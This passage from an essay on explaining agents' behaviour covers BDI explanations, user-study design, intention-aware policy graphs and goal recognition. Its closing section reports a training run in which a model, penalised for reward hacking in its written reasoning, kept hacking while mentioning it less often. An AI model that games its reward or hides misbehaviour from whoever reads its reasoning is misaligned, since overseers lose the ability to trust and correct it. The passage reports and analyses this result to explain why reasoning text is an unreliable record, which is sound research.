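Explanations that cited goals did badly here, although people had often preferred them in the early studies. This is probably because the user had given the robot its goal, so "I want to load the dishwasher" told the user nothing new. A child watching a health robot, by contrast, may not know what it is trying to teach. People seem to value whichever factor they don't already know, so there is probably no useful general answer to whether goals or beliefs make better explanations.

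Wang and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to decide when to explain. For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects next. If its next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. If the sets start empty, the robot explains each pair of consecutive actions once. A programmer can avoid some of these explanations by adding obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and walking through it, and can keep separate sets for each user.

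This takes little computation, but it assumes that surprise depends only on the previous action. If the robot has explained why it went from the table to the dishwasher, it won't explain the same movement again, even if the user has since asked it to wash the cups by hand. Participants also rated explanations written for the questionnaire, so the ratings don't show how well people would like the robot's own choice of when to speak and what to say.

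### Preference is a poor guide to effectiveness

Winikoff found higher trust with contrastive explanations, even though people did not consistently prefer them, and he cites a similar result from Amitai and colleagues (2024) in another setting. He also cites a study by Omeiza and colleagues (2021), in which contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's actions did not significantly improve understanding but did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Because an explanation can help with one task and not another, a builder has to decide which task matters.

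For a coffee agent, preference may be all that matters. For a care robot, the user needs to know when to object. Suppose that two versions of an explanation lead people to accept the robot's decisions at these rates:

| | Good decisions accepted | Bad decisions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 90% |
| Version B | 85% | 30% |

Version A would probably score higher on a questionnaire about trust, but version B is much better at helping people tell good decisions from bad ones. Winikoff's study can't detect this kind of difference, because both of his systems behaved sensibly in every scenario. More trust in them was appropriate, but the same explanations might have raised trust in a faulty robot just as much.

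Self-rated understanding has a similar weakness. A person who hears "Ann was out" may feel sure they understand Jo's agent, even if the agent is the quality-first version, which would have gone to the shop anyway.

### A test that a builder could run

A builder who wants to know whether an agent's explanations work could do the following:

1. Generate explanations from real runs of the agent. Include runs where a condition ruled out an option, where a preference decided between open options, and where an earlier attempt failed. Before anyone else reads them, check every stated reason against the log. This would have caught the drone's mention of the wrong task.

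2. Show each person what the agent did and ask what they had expected it to do instead. Use their answer as the foil. This avoids explaining why a drone isn't charging to someone who wants to know why it isn't guiding a rescuer.

3. Randomly assign people to a contrastive explanation, an edited full explanation, no explanation, or a text of similar length that only describes the action. The last group shows whether the reasons help or whether people just like being told something. To test valuings or links, add and remove them separately, and keep the length as similar as possible.

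4. Change one fact and ask what the agent will do. For example: "Tomorrow Ann is in and Jo has money. Where will the agent go?" Run the agent to get the correct answer. Ask how confident people are too, because a confident wrong answer can do more harm than an admission of ignorance.

5. Include some runs in which the agent makes a mistake, such as refusing someone a pizza because of an outdated health record. Ask people whether they would accept or overrule each decision, and count good and bad decisions separately.

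6. Ask about preference and trust last, so that these questions don't influence the predictions. Vary the order in which the explanations appear.

7. Decide on the main measure and the number of participants in advance. If each person answers one prediction question, it takes about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct. That is more than four times the size of Winikoff's groups. Asking each person several questions reduces the number needed, but the analysis must then allow for the fact that answers from the same person are related.

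8. Let some participants use the agent for a few weeks and then repeat the prediction questions. Record which explanations they open, skip or turn off. An explanation that helps on the first day may be a nuisance by the thirtieth.

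## Explaining agents that were not programmed with beliefs and desires

The rules for explaining Jo's agent all start from beliefs and plans that the program stores. A policy learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn more reward, usually stores neither. It takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action, while a language model outputs text. To explain either by beliefs and desires, someone has to infer those beliefs and desires from outside.

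An inferred reason may fit everything the system does without having produced any of it. A reason is *operative* if it produced the choice, and *ascribed* if an observer attributes it to the system because it fits the behaviour. An observer can identify which reasons were operative from a BDI interpreter's log, but may have only ascribed reasons for a learned system.

### Building a graph from recorded behaviour

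Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, ascribe desires and intentions to an agent from a record of what it did. They don't need its program or its reward function. They test the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits, scoops the soup into a dish and delivers it. The method has five steps:

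1. **Record the agent.** Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues used 1,500 games of up to 400 steps.
2. **Simplify the states.** A few statements describe each moment, such as what the cook is holding and whether the pot is empty.
3. **Count.** For each simplified state s, the program counts how often the agent was in it, which action a the agent took and which state s′ came next. The result is a policy graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them.
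4. **Propose desires.** A person guesses what the agent wants. Each desire d consists of a set of states, S(d), and an action, a(d), that fulfils the desire in those states. For delivering soup, the cook must have soup and face the service counter, and the action is "interact".
5. **Compute intentions.** For each state, the program works out I(d, s), the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil d from s.

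Outside S(d), this probability is the average over whatever may happen next. Inside S(d), the agent may also fulfil the desire immediately:

```
s outside S(d):  I(d, s) = Σ P(a, s′ | s) × I(d, s′)

s inside S(d):   I(d, s) = P(a(d) | s)
                         + Σ P(a, s′ | s) × I(d, s′),  for a ≠ a(d)
```

The program works backwards from S(d) and stops following a path when its contribution becomes tiny. It attributes an intention only where I(d, s) reaches a threshold C, which the user chooses. An "intention" here is a forecast, not a plan the agent has committed to, as it would be in a BDI agent.

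Suppose an observer watches Jo's agent leave the lobby 100 times. It gets coffee from the kitchen 20 times and goes out to the street 80 times, and on 72 of those street trips it buys coffee at the shop. For the desire to buy shop coffee, the intention is 0.72 in the lobby and 0.9 in the street. With C at 0.5, the graph supports saying that the agent in the lobby intends to buy coffee from the shop.

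In the lobby, the intention to get kitchen coffee is only 0.2, which is too low for the method to attribute, so walking to the kitchen counts as unintentional. Yet the agent may have gone there deliberately on the days when it had no money. If the observer adds money to the description of each state, the lobby splits into two states with a clear intention in each. The choice of what to record therefore has much the same effect as the choice of option conditions in a goal tree.

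### Answering what, why and how

The graph can answer three questions. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose intention reaches the threshold. "Why would you do a?" returns a desire that the action makes more likely to succeed, measured by

Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I(d, s′) − I(d, s)

In the lobby, going out to the street raises the intention to buy shop coffee by 0.18. An action that lowers an intention on average can still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the program also reports how likely an improvement is and how large it would be. If no attributed desire passes either test, the action counts as unintentional.

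The answer to "How do you plan to do it?" is a path that moves at each step to the reachable state with the highest intention. A second version samples many paths and includes those that fail.

In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cook standing in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hands. Its intention to deliver soup has a value of 0.505, and it interacts with the pot because doing so adds 0.08 to that value. Its plan is to scoop the soup, go right, go down and deliver. The plan is optimistic because it begins with an outcome that raises the intention to 0.82, a much larger gain than average.

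The value of 0.505 also needs explaining. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues examined the graph further and found that the cook often gives up on serving when its partner is near the dishes and may be fetching one. A person would probably mention this, but none of the three answers does. The researchers leave it to later work to identify which features of a state make an agent commit to a desire.

The answers also leave out valuings and the agent's own beliefs. A state in the graph records only what the observer could see, so if the agent goes to Ann's office because of a false belief, the graph shows only a walk to an empty room.

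### How much behaviour the graph explains

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention, and reliability as the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the method has attributed it. Raising C improves reliability but reduces interpretability.

With C at 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with a 91% chance of fulfilling it. Agents that specialised in delivering soup in a cramped kitchen had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. Two agents that could reach neither a pot nor the service counter had none, because nobody had proposed a desire to pass things to a partner.

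The 91% is an average over only the states that score at least 50%, so it is less impressive than it looks. An agent that acted at random also did well on this measure, because in a few states, which made up less than 0.1% of its time, random moves were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. The method therefore attributed an intention to an agent that had none.

Another test suggests that the measures can miss a serious fault in the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built copies of their agents that choose actions using only the graph's probabilities. One original agent scored 107.99 on average. When the graph omitted the position of the agent's partner, they report a difference of −107.99, which probably means that the copy scored zero. (Under their printed formula, the copy would have scored exactly twice as much as the original, which seems much less likely.) When the graph included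 the partner's position, the copy scored about as well as the original. Yet the two intention measures were nearly the same for both graphs. These measures are calculated from the graph, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the graph has captured what the agent responds to.

### A car that brakes for no listed reason

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. It proposes safe desires, such as keeping to a lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. The method attributed at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and the car then had a 92.0% chance of fulfilling it.

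In one scene, another vehicle cuts in and the car brakes almost to a halt. The method attributes to the car an intention to change lanes to the right, with a value of 0.589, but the best action for that would have been to accelerate and turn right. The program explains the braking as furthering a lane change to the *left*, because braking has a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason is that the car was avoiding a collision, but the program could not give that reason because avoiding obstacles was not on the list of desires. Montese and colleagues recognise this and plan to extend the list.

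Among the unsafe desires, the method attributes an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time, based on what the car does near stop signs. But a car that failed to detect the sign would behave in the same way, and on Malle's account it could not have ignored the sign intentionally. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know what the car had detected, which the graph doesn't contain.

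An agent can also have a high intention value for a goal simply because the goal is easy to reach. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes comparing this value with the *potential* intention, the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to reach the goal. If Jo's agent could always have continued from the street to the shop, its potential intention in the street would be 1, compared with an actual intention of 0.9. A large gap would suggest that the agent was not really trying to reach the goal.

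### Justifying an observer's guess

Goal recognition programs also infer an agent's goals from its actions. Explaining their output means justifying that inference, which is a different task from reporting why the agent acted.

Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, measure how strongly an observation e supports goal g over goal g′, given other information c:

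woe(g / g′ : e | c) = log [P(g | e, c) / P(g′ | e, c)]

Suppose an observer sees Jo's agent in the street and concludes that its goal is 80% likely to be the shop and 10% likely to be the kitchen. The weight is the natural logarithm of 80/10, or about 2.1. The formula assumes that the two goals were equally likely beforehand. Otherwise, part of the ratio would reflect the observer's earlier opinion rather than the new evidence.

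An explanation of this kind can make a poor guess look well supported. *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the evidence against the guess. In its example, three rovers collect rock and soil for one of six possible missions. The recogniser gives missions 2 and 6 the highest probabilities, 23.7% and 22.5%. An *impact* explanation names these missions and the observation that raised their probabilities most, a rover's move from waypoint 5 to waypoint 2.

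A *critique* explanation adds that another rover has since moved towards places where neither mission needs soil, and that every observation so far fits missions 1 and 4. The program finds such conflicts by using a separate model of the task to work out which mission requirements each action brings closer to being met.

In a user study, da Silva Ferreira and colleagues found that people stuck with the recogniser's predictions even when a critique pointed out the flaws and listed the counter-evidence, although they rated critiques better in most respects.

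### BDI agents with learned parts

A designer can keep some operative reasons on record by putting learned components inside a BDI agent. Agiollo and Omicini sort such hybrids by the part of the reasoning cycle that machine learning takes over. They found few that learn desires and none that use learning to generate options. How much an explainer can recover depends on where the learned part sits. In Jo's agent, the possibilities would include these:

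| Learned part | What the agent can still explain | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| An image classifier that checks whether Ann is in | it chose the shop because it believed Ann was out | why the classifier reached that result |
| A language model that chooses between open plans | which plans were open, and why the others were closed | why it preferred the shop |
| A learned controller that handles the walk | why it was going to the shop | why it took a particular turning |
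| A language model that sets the goals | how it pursued the goal of getting coffee | why it took up that goal |

The second arrangement loses the valuing, which people have tended to find the most useful part of an explanation. A better design would have the language model estimate the quality and price of each coffee and leave the comparison to a fixed rule. The estimates might still be wrong, but the agent could truthfully report how it used them.

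Agiollo and Omicini find that when a language model coordinates the whole agent, the agent's desires and intentions exist only as embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes with. Winikoff's rules could not use these embeddings as input.

*Active Inference* (2026) argues for a design that keeps beliefs and preferences explicit without using a library of plans. The agent stores a preference as a high prior probability for the observations it wants, separately from its belief about the present state. It selects a policy by calculating how well each is expected to satisfy its preferences and reduce its uncertainty. These quantities produce the choice, so an explanation that cites them is faithful. The explanation is also intelligible if the variables stand for things a person can name, which is easier to arrange for a coffee machine than for busy traffic.

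### Is a reason that predicts good enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends ascribed reasons in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, if this works reliably across a wide range of behaviour, the system really does have those beliefs and desires. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders some shares. If they don't see that the stockbroker could have placed the same order through countless other movements, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

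Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that ascribing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous and may not be strictly correct. They still think it is worthwhile if the result is useful, reliable and easy to interpret, since people explain each other's actions this way all the time.

The main objection is that an agent's behaviour doesn't establish how it works inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation up to a given length. An observer could predict its behaviour by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

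For a more ordinary case, suppose one version of Jo's agent prefers the shop to Ann's office and the office to the kitchen, while another follows Jason's default rule with the plans listed in that order. As long as the coffee stays the same, their policy graphs are identical, but the preference is an operative reason only in the first.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If both agents learn that the kitchen has an excellent new machine, the first may start going there, while the second will continue as before until someone edits the file. A user who only needs to find Jo's agent tomorrow morning can therefore rely on an ascribed preference, but an engineer who wants to change the agent's behaviour can't.

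Some methods explain an agent's action with any reason that fits it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline that judges a learned agent's decisions with a graph of arguments for and against an action. The pipeline uses a procedure like Bench-Capon's to work out which arguments stand, given the facts of the situation. If the result matches what the agent did, the graph can justify the decision, even when the decision was wrong. This may show whether the action was defensible, but the agent need not have considered any of the arguments.

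### When a language model writes down its reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that training can make this text a less complete record of the model's operative reasons, even though it looks like a direct one. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

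Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the change came from new unmentioned hacks, and the model probably also used fewer telltale words when it did mention a hack.

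In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, this was one small run, and the size of the effect could differ in a larger model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

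A model's written reasoning is part of its output, so training can change which reasons appear in it without removing the underlying behaviour. A BDI agent's log doesn't have this weakness, because the interpreter writes it automatically and no reward depends on how it reads. Even when a reason does appear in a model's written reasoning, that doesn't prove it affected the model's behaviour.

The but-for test used earlier on Jo's agent can help here too. An investigator can change the fact that a model cites, rerun the model several times and see whether its choice changes. As before, an unchanged choice doesn't prove that the model invented the reason, because it may have had a second reason that it didn't write down.
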